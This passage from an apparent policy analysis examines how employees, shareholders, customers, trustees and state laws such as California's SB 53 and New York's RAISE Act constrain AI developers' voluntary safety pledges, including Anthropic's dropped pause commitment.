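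Employees also own shares. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. A researcher who sold 10% of a $10 million stake would still lose $900,000 if a pause cut the share price by a tenth. Coxon's resignation shows that money doesn't keep everyone quiet, but owning shares gives the rest of the staff a reason to hope that a pause won't be necessary.

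The clearest display of employee power at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive and he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, but the episode still shows the pressure a safety board would face if employees sided with management.

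Employees who supported diversity programs had less bargaining power than AI researchers have, because they were spread across ordinary jobs and most employers could replace them. An employee who opposed a program could sue under the False Claims Act and collect a share of the settlement, as Lockheed Martin's former vice president did, but no law offers AI researchers a comparable reward for exposing a broken safety promise.

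### What the public wants and what state laws enforce

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Like the consumers Edelman surveyed in 2020, respondents gave up nothing by answering this way. The question combined safety with data security, which people worry about for different reasons. It was also about government rules, so the result doesn't show that anyone would penalize a company for breaking its own promise. Opinions like these affect companies mainly when lawmakers act on them.

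Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law makes parts of a voluntary framework legally binding but leaves the hardest choices to the company.

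| Part of a framework | What SB 53 requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Publish a framework and follow it | How demanding it is |
| Danger thresholds | Explain how it sets and assesses them | Where they lie |
| Safeguards | Describe them, including security for unreleased model weights | Which ones are good enough |
| Revisions | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether to weaken the framework |
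| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance | How much to promise |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the state, usually within 15 days | How to prevent the next one |
| Pausing | Nothing, unless the framework promises it | Whether to promise it |

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it didn't prevent this. A company that breaks its published framework can face a penalty, but one that weakens the framework first and explains why has complied. The law may encourage companies to delete promises they might not keep. Companies can also put their more ambitious commitments in a separate document from the one the law requires. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

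The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes. The fine alone would not deter a developer from releasing a model worth $1 billion. A finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost it more, because shareholders could use the finding in a lawsuit and customers might stop believing its other assurances.

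The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who takes a concern to METR first may have less protection than one who goes directly to the government, even though METR is better equipped to understand the problem.

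New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027 with similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the part closest to a legal pause commitment. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition before signing the bill that December. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so companies can't be sure how long either law will last.

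### How the supporters compare

The groups behind AI pledges differ from those behind the climate and diversity pledges, and so do the ways they can act.

| Group | What it wants from AI developers | Its leverage | What it has done | In the climate and diversity cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Mostly growth and returns on spending | Almost no votes at Anthropic, and founder control at Alphabet and Meta | Asked about government use and spending | Index managers backed pledges with votes, then withdrew |
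| Trust or foundation | The company's public mission | Can elect or remove directors | Approves Anthropic's Risk Reports, but didn't save its pause commitment | No close equivalent |
| Customers | Better, cheaper models with few interruptions | Can switch to a rival | Downloaded Claude during the Pentagon dispute | Boycotted Target over its retreat and Bud Light for the opposite reason |
| Employees | Divided between safety, the mission and the share price | Scarce skills and inside knowledge | Resigned and spoke publicly | Helped prompt the pledges, but some former staff later sued over them |
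| The public and lawmakers | Safety rules, with disagreement over how strict | Fines, disclosure rules and elections | Passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Some governments encouraged the pledges, then Republican officials attacked them |

Shareholders and customers do little to hold AI developers to their safety pledges. Some pressure does come from employees, the companies' internal oversight bodies, and the states that have made parts of the safety frameworks law. The earlier climate, ESG and diversity pledges had less shareholder support than is commonly assumed, since most of it had gone before the 2024 election.

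Much of the support for AI pledges is inside the companies. Texas could sue the asset managers, but it had little power over Anthropic's researchers or trustees. Management can dismiss a researcher, though, and founders can keep a trust one board seat short of a majority. The companies would have found it harder to ignore an outside shareholder with votes.
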